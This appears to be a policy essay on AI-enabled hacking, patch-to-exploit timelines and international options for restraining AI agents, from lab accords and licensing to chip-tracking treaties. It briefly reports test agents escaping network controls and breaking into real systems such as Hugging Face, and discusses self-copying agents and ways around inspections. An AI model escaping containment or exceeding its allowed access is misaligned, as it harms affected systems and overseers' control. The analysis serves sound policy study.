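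In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

Those figures make Glasswing look worse than it was. Most of the findings were candidates that nobody had yet checked, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the record omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Anthropic later gave a higher figure of 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). It is not clear why this differs so much from VulnCheck's count. Even by Anthropic's figures, maintainers had fixed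 only about one flaw in eight.

Companies repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a weaker, publicly available model to fix more than 2,100 flaws. This suggests that defenders are short of people with the time and authority to change the code, and a better model for finding flaws won't supply them.

The flaws also don't run out quickly. In November, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI's specialised model had found another 81 in Firefox, months after Mozilla fixed the 271. Some may have been in new code. Still, a follower's model doesn't have to find everything the leader's can, only one useful flaw that hasn't been fixed.

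### A published fix can help the attacker

A head start of several months protects users only while a flaw stays secret. Once a software maker publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw before many users have installed the fix.

Epoch AI's *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and no attempt was given more than 48.

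The low price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same spending. Ament and colleagues' result shows that a follower's model can be good enough to beat a major browser's update schedule, though they make no claim about whether open models favour attackers overall.

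Suppose an attacker needs two days to turn a fix into an attack. Users who receive the fix within a day are safe from that attack, while those who receive it after a week are exposed for five days. An organisation that takes 30 days to test and install it is exposed for 28. A six-month lead for the leader's model would not change any of these numbers.

A faster attacker would not gain much either. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that Mythos needed less than six hours for each of its working attacks on Windows. But an organisation that updates monthly is almost as exposed to a model that needs two days as to one that needs six hours. Axios explains that organisations often have good reasons to delay, since a faulty update can crash their systems and many updates require them to switch something off.

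Keeping fixes secret for longer helps, but secrets leak. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from little more than a rough idea of it. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, and Anthropic plans to cut its normal wait before disclosing serious flaws from 90 days to 30, starting in January 2027. A shorter wait puts more pressure on slow companies but gives overworked volunteers less time.

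### Can a tool-like defender keep up?

If the leaders kept their systems tool-like, people would approve each defensive step while attackers let their agents act without approval. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks defenders already face this imbalance.

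Chismon argues that an attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the break-in either works or doesn't, whereas a defender may never know whether a change prevented anything. Chismon also argues that mistakes are worse for defenders. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

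This is a disadvantage for tool-like defence, but it is greater for some tasks than others. Chismon's agency, the NCSC, suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, importance, predictability and reversibility. For example, an agent could isolate a suspicious laptop for an hour without asking, but a person would decide whether to disconnect a hospital's patient records. The NCSC is also planning a national system called Cyber Shield, in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and essential services.

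A leader that gave up agents completely would also lose some of its ability to find flaws. The software that Anthropic shares with Glasswing partners uses several agents to scan different parts of a program. A cautious laboratory could keep such agents for defence and let people approve the fixes, but it would have to contain the agents. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The leaders' stronger systems can therefore cause some of the harm they are supposed to prevent.

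### Attacks have risen, but most were preventable

The predicted wave of attacks did not arrive for much of 2026. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them.

Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One framework, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

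But the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with familiar tools, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. This partly supports the optimists, because a well-run organisation could stop most of these agents without a stronger AI model of its own. However, many organisations are not well run, and an agent can try to break into all of them without needing rest.

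A hypothetical example shows why this can cause serious harm without catastrophe. Suppose an agent attacks 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 99% chance of keeping it out. If their defences are independent, the agent will almost certainly breach at least one hospital and will breach ten on average, but there is practically no chance that it will breach a hundred. If the hospitals all depend on the same program instead, and that program has a 1% chance of containing a flaw the agent can use, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that the agent will breach all 1,000 at once.

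Glasswing concentrated on software that huge numbers of organisations use, so it may have done more to prevent a catastrophe than to prevent ordinary break-ins. One could not tell this from the number of fixes.

The defenders' position could also worsen quickly. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reconsider their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says the agency wants organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind in hacking, as Epoch AI estimated in October, one could pass the same test by the middle of 2027.

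### Using the lag to adapt

Helen Toner calls such a period an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer begins when a leading model first reaches a dangerous ability and ends when that ability becomes widely available. Like Pilz, Heim and Brown, Toner thinks falling costs make the spread hard to stop for long. She argues that a government that tried would need increasingly intrusive controls on more and more people, and would do better to use the buffer to prepare.

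In the 2024 paper *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability once it has spread to a given extent. Society can prepare by making people less likely to attempt a harmful use, making attempts less likely to succeed, or limiting the damage afterwards. For the online shop, the police could arrest more thieves, the programmer could repair the payment code, and the owner could keep backups and insurance.

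The effects of these measures multiply. If thieves attack shops 100 times a year, succeed in 10% of attempts and cause $50,000 of damage per success, the expected annual loss is $500,000. Halving all three numbers reduces it to $62,500, or one eighth. Because no single measure has to be perfect, adaptation is well suited to serious but recoverable harm.

The buffer between leaders and followers is useful only if people act during it, and Glasswing suggests that many will lack the time or staff to do so. The buffer could also end overnight if someone stole a leader's weights.

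Adaptation may also make defenders dependent on a few companies. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warns that organisations will need access to the best AI tools to meet the new standard of defence, and that most will have to get them from frontier companies. That access can disappear suddenly, as it did for foreigners in June, when the US government barred them from Anthropic's most advanced models.

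The buffer exists only because a leader reaches the dangerous ability first, which is a further difficulty for anyone who wants the leaders to hold back. If every cautious laboratory stopped short of that ability, a follower might reach it before anyone had tested it or prepared for it. A tool-like model that could find and explain flaws would preserve some of the warning, provided it stayed ahead in the relevant skills. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to limits on development and access, which seems wiser than relying on adaptation alone.

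### Harms that a head start may not stop

This strategy is unusually well suited to defending against hacking, because engineers can test a defence in a simulation, copy a fix to millions of computers and restore many damaged systems from backups. Fraud is similar in some ways, since a bank can delay a suspicious payment and sometimes recover the money.

Stronger systems offer less protection against biological weapons. A stronger model might help scientists detect an outbreak or design a vaccine, but they would still need time to test, manufacture and distribute it, and people would already have died by then. One successful attack could be a catastrophe, so lowering the average loss is not enough. The leaders' advantage is more useful before an attack, when governments can still make dangerous materials harder to obtain, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen orders.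 An attacker also needs laboratory skills and equipment, which a capable agent does not provide by itself.

An agent that copies itself widely could also spread faster than a stronger defender could remove it. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 2,048 in the eleven days OpenAI took to notice its escaped agents. To stop the growth, defenders would have to find nearly all the copies on machines belonging to thousands of owners, some of whom would not cooperate.

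The need for chips makes such rapid growth difficult for a large model. Running 2,048 separate copies of Kimi K3, at sixteen H200s each, would take nearly 33,000 chips, and someone would probably notice that they were missing. A smaller model could spread across ordinary gaming computers, but it would be less capable. Copies could also share a model or use stolen accounts with a hosting company, but the company could cut them off. A self-copying agent could therefore do serious harm well before it could cause a catastrophe, and defenders would have a better chance of stopping it while it still depended on chips or accounts that others controlled.

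## Could laboratories and states agree to prevent it?

If the people able to build dangerous agents agreed to wait, everyone else would have longer to prepare. This would be similar to Bostrom's principle of conformity, under which actors leave a risky decision to the group. A few laboratories could agree quickly, but developers outside the agreement could carry on. A worldwide treaty would leave out far fewer developers, but governments that distrust one another would have to accept inspections. Either agreement would last only if members could detect violations and nobody stood to gain too much by breaking it.

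### A few leading laboratories

The leading American companies have already signed one agreement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk joined President Trump in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that each company promised strong internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to study the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

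On 9 November Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several smaller companies went further by signing the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) commits developers to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That would apply to tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and the signatories set no shared limits on risk.

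Neither agreement stops a company from building agents. If the companies did agree not to sell agents that run unsupervised or train models on long autonomous tasks, rivals would notice a forbidden product as soon as it went on sale. They would probably learn of forbidden training only from an employee. The governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for employees who report such things.

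A company that broke an agreement not to build agents would win customers while the others held back. Some companies would not join. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. Rivals that agree not to sell a product may break competition law, so they would probably need a government's approval.

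Companies would give up less by sharing information. They already exchange details of abusive customers, and the White House promised in its memorandum NSTM-4 to help them identify distillation. The Paris signatories want to add early warnings about serious incidents in which developers lose control of AI. OpenAI's agents were getting around network controls two months before they broke into Hugging Face, so early warnings might have given other laboratories time to check their own tests. But a company can keep a near miss secret, and reporting one gives regulators and competitors something to use against it.

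### Every developer in one country

A government can bind companies that would never agree to limits voluntarily, for example by requiring a licence before they release a powerful model. The United States says it has no such system. Just Security notes that the executive order of June 2026 uses the word "voluntary" in both of its main provisions, including the one on government reviews of frontier models. It adds that the administration could not lawfully have required permits without citing an existing law or getting a new one from Congress.

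In practice the government did control releases that same month, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary. Officials were apparently responding to a report from Amazon that someone had got past a model's safeguards, and they applied no formal test or agreed threshold.

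Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group of organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only.

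A secret framework is a poor way to restrain agents, because a developer cannot tell whether giving a model more autonomy would lead officials to block it. Controls on release also come too late to prevent accidents during testing. A published licence that covered training could deal with both problems. Officials would notice an unlicensed product at once, but they would need inspections, records from cloud companies or a tip from an employee to find an unlicensed training run.

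Foreign rivals would gain even if every domestic company obeyed. Stratfor warns that the American restrictions could slow innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. A government can stop foreign companies from selling unlicensed agents in its market, but has much less power over a model its citizens have already downloaded.

### Restricting open weights

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should keep the weights of the most advanced systems away from terrorists and small hostile states. Guarding those weights from thieves would make little sense if the developer could then publish them. A government could therefore require developers to get permission before releasing the weights of any system above a certain level of ability. A breach would be easy to notice, because the weights would be public, but nobody could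 undo it. The threat of a large fine would therefore have to deter the developer beforehand.

A United States rule restricting the publication of open models would do little at first, since the strongest ones come from China, where a similar rule would have far more effect. Any developer that kept publishing after the others stopped would gain their users.

Supporters of open weights say that releasing weights helps safety research. The Paris signatories acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models for research, innovation and safety. A researcher who wants to study what happens inside a model, or retrain it to see whether a safeguard survives, needs the weights. If companies kept all weights private, outside researchers would need permission from the companies whose claims they wanted to check.

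Much of this work does not require the strongest model. The Arctic-SWE team learned a good deal about how agent training fails by using models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. A rule that applied only to the most capable models would not restrict such research, but researchers would miss any dangerous behaviour that appears only in those models. A government could give approved researchers access to them, but somebody would have to decide whom to approve.

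### The United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier developers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but developers elsewhere continued, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

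Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, have drafted a treaty for a coalition that these two countries would lead. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale.

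Governments would enforce the cap by tracking chips. Each would register the AI chips it already had, and the others would check the register using sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and spies. New chips are easier to count because few factories make them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running at half their top 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

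Inspectors would also have to check what the registered chips were being used for. At first, inspectors would need regular physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could report whether a chip was training a model or running one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that chips should also report their location. But an owner can refuse to update a chip's built-in software, and no mechanism helps with a chip that inspectors don't know about. If a million smuggled H100s really are in China, finding them would take enormous effort.

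Reinforcement learning makes inspection even harder. Much of the computing in a reinforcement learning run is used to generate attempts at tasks, and in data from a monitor on the chip, this may look like ordinary use of a finished model.

Whether a state would cheat depends on what it could gain and lose. Let G be the value to it of finishing a secret project, L the cost of getting caught, and d the chance that others catch it in time. Cheating does not pay if:

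d > G / (G + L)

If a party to an agreement would gain 10 from a successful secret project and lose 5 if caught, the other parties need at least a 67% chance of catching it to deter it. If it would lose 40, a 20% chance is enough. A state that expected superintelligence to give it lasting military dominance would value success very highly, so ordinary sanctions would deter it only if detection were almost certain.

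### Deterrence by sabotage

Two hostile states might restrain each other without signing anything. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state close to building superintelligence would frighten its rivals whether or not it could control the result, and that they would therefore sabotage the project. A rival could begin by secretly spoiling a training run, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and finally bomb the data centre. If both states expected this, neither would try to build superintelligence. The researchers call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war.

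Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep the arrangement stable by explaining in advance what would provoke each response, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside them. Spies would do much of the detecting. A state would gain by breaking the arrangement only if it could finish before anyone stopped it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that each side would need to see what the other was building and be able to disrupt it. Its examples of past sabotage include Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. The record is mixed, since North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security could make secret sabotage impossible, leaving states with only missiles to threaten each other, which would be dangerously unstable.

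MAIM suits projects large enough for spies to identify. It offers little protection against a small team with a rack of chips, and for terrorists Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose controls on chips and weights. It is also unclear which agents would justify an attack. Both countries already build agents, and each would have to guess which of the other's training runs was too dangerous to tolerate.

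### Everyone with enough chips

A pause by two countries would lose its value as others caught up, so Scher and colleagues want every country to join their treaty. Members would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out. If one of those states tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to disrupt the project. The last developer to keep building would gain the most, because all its rivals would have stopped.

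Better algorithms would weaken this cap, just as they weaken a fixed limit on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. On that trend, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. Sixteen privately owned H100s could then train it in about 80 days instead of two years. After a little more than four years, the run would need less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would monitor it.

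The draft treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research. Officials would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. That estimate dates from 2025. Agents have since learned to do most of the engineering in a research project, so the number of people governments would need to watch may be growing quickly.

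Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful technology, end the United States' lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and hurt the AI industry. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. Anyone who thinks extinction is a real possibility may still accept these losses, but they are far too great for someone worried mainly about break-ins at schools and hospitals.

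### Would restriction concentrate power?

Each of these schemes gives somebody the power to decide who may build or use strong AI. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The institute prefers that laboratories voluntarily show new models to CAISI a few weeks before release, which would require no new law.

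The withdrawal of Anthropic's models lends some support to this objection. Transformer says it was hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or dislike of the company. Licensing can also protect large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors, from smaller competitors that can't. A ban on powerful agents that exempted armies and intelligence agencies would leave those agents with the organisations best able to use them against people.

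Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They argue that doing nothing would be worse, because superintelligence could put between one and ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This argument holds only if someone can build and control superintelligence. It does not justify strict licensing of the agents that companies sell now.

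The objection is strongest when officials decide case by case and in secret. It is weaker when a law states the threshold, sets a deadline for a decision and lets the developer challenge a refusal in court. International inspectors could make it harder for a government to apply the rules selectively, but only if it let them examine its own projects.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments agreed in the autumn that they ought to control AI, but they did not agree on limits. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The United States and China did not sign. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification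 and bring states together when models reach certain levels of ability.

Neither country signed the Paris Call either, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The Dutch government lists nine governments among the signatories, including those of Britain, France and Japan. Stanciuc counts six, leaving out Britain and Japan.

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested that they could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he was speaking at a summit in Barbados, where participants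 also proposed regional pools of chips to give poorer countries basic computing power. Pools would put chips in more countries, but inspectors could watch a few shared sites more easily than many private ones.

Britain wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves good purposes. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) says the government will pursue the compact before it introduces an AI law at home. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the support of the United States and China.

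American support for an agreement looks unlikely for now. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation". Yet his administration has blocked and delayed American models and restricted the computing power that Chinese companies can rent abroad. It seems more willing to impose limits that it alone controls than to accept limits that also bind it.

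### Does any agreement limit agency?

None of the agreements or proposals from late 2026 says how autonomous an AI system may be.

| Text | Backers | Closest it comes to limiting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 20 countries and the European Commission | Says AI must stay under human direction and control |
| White House accord | Trump and six company leaders | Internal controls and audits |
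| Paris Call | Nine governments and nine companies, by the Dutch count | Shared evaluation of risks from "growing autonomy", and ways to shut models down |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | People can step in when AI goes wrong |

The draft treaty doesn't limit agency either. It would let anyone keep sixteen H100 chips unmonitored. Kimi K3 needs sixteen H200s, which calculate at the same speed. Unless negotiators added a rule against it, someone who had already downloaded K3 could therefore run it as an agent without inspection. Scher and colleagues concede that limits on training are not enough once someone has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run.

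Limits on training would also miss much of the work that turns an existing model into a better agent. The Arctic-SWE team's most successful small run took about two days on eight B200s. Even if the chips ran at top speed, that is less than 10²² FLOP, not counting the training of the base model. Eight B200s are equivalent to about eighteen H100s, which is slightly over the private limit, but a team could stay under it by using seven and training for a few hours longer.

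Chips are physical objects that use electricity, and an inspector can count them. But a data centre could run K3 as a chatbot during an inspection and add the agent loop as soon as the inspector left. To detect that, the inspector would have to read the model's inputs and outputs continuously and work out whether a person had really approved each action. Few companies would let a foreign government read their customers' work.

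Inspectors might do better by looking at how developers train their models. Under the draft treaty, medium-sized runs could use only approved methods. Negotiators could leave reinforcement learning on long tasks off the approved list. A company that builds millions of sandboxes, as Moonshot did for K3, would struggle to hide them. Small projects would still escape, although a cap on chips, like export controls, could limit how many agents anyone runs at once.

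### Two precedents from arms control

Agreements on nuclear testing and biological weapons show what makes restraint work. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only three governments had to sign, and each could detect the others' larger explosions from a distance. They also gave up little, because they could keep testing underground, which the treaty still allowed because they had failed to agree on inspections. All three stopped testing in the atmosphere, but France and China, which had not signed, continued until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

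The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was open to every country and had no system of inspections. Equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for weapons, so outsiders could not easily tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, gaining weapons that its rivals had given up. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

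| | Atmospheric nuclear tests | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Governments needed | Three at first | Every country able to make them |
| Could outsiders see a breach? | Usually | Seldom |
| Cost of complying | Low, because underground tests continued | Giving up a whole class of weapon |

Very large training runs resemble atmospheric nuclear tests because few organisations can carry them out and many of the signs are visible. But stopping them would require a much greater sacrifice, because the test ban let weapons development continue, while a cap on training would halt what the companies most want to do. Small agents are more like biological weapons, since many people could run them and they look like ordinary software from the outside.

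Negotiators who followed the example of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty would begin by restricting the activities they could detect. They might ban the largest training runs for new agents and limit how many chips anyone could use to run agents without supervision. They would leave small agents to the police and to whoever defends the computers those agents attack.
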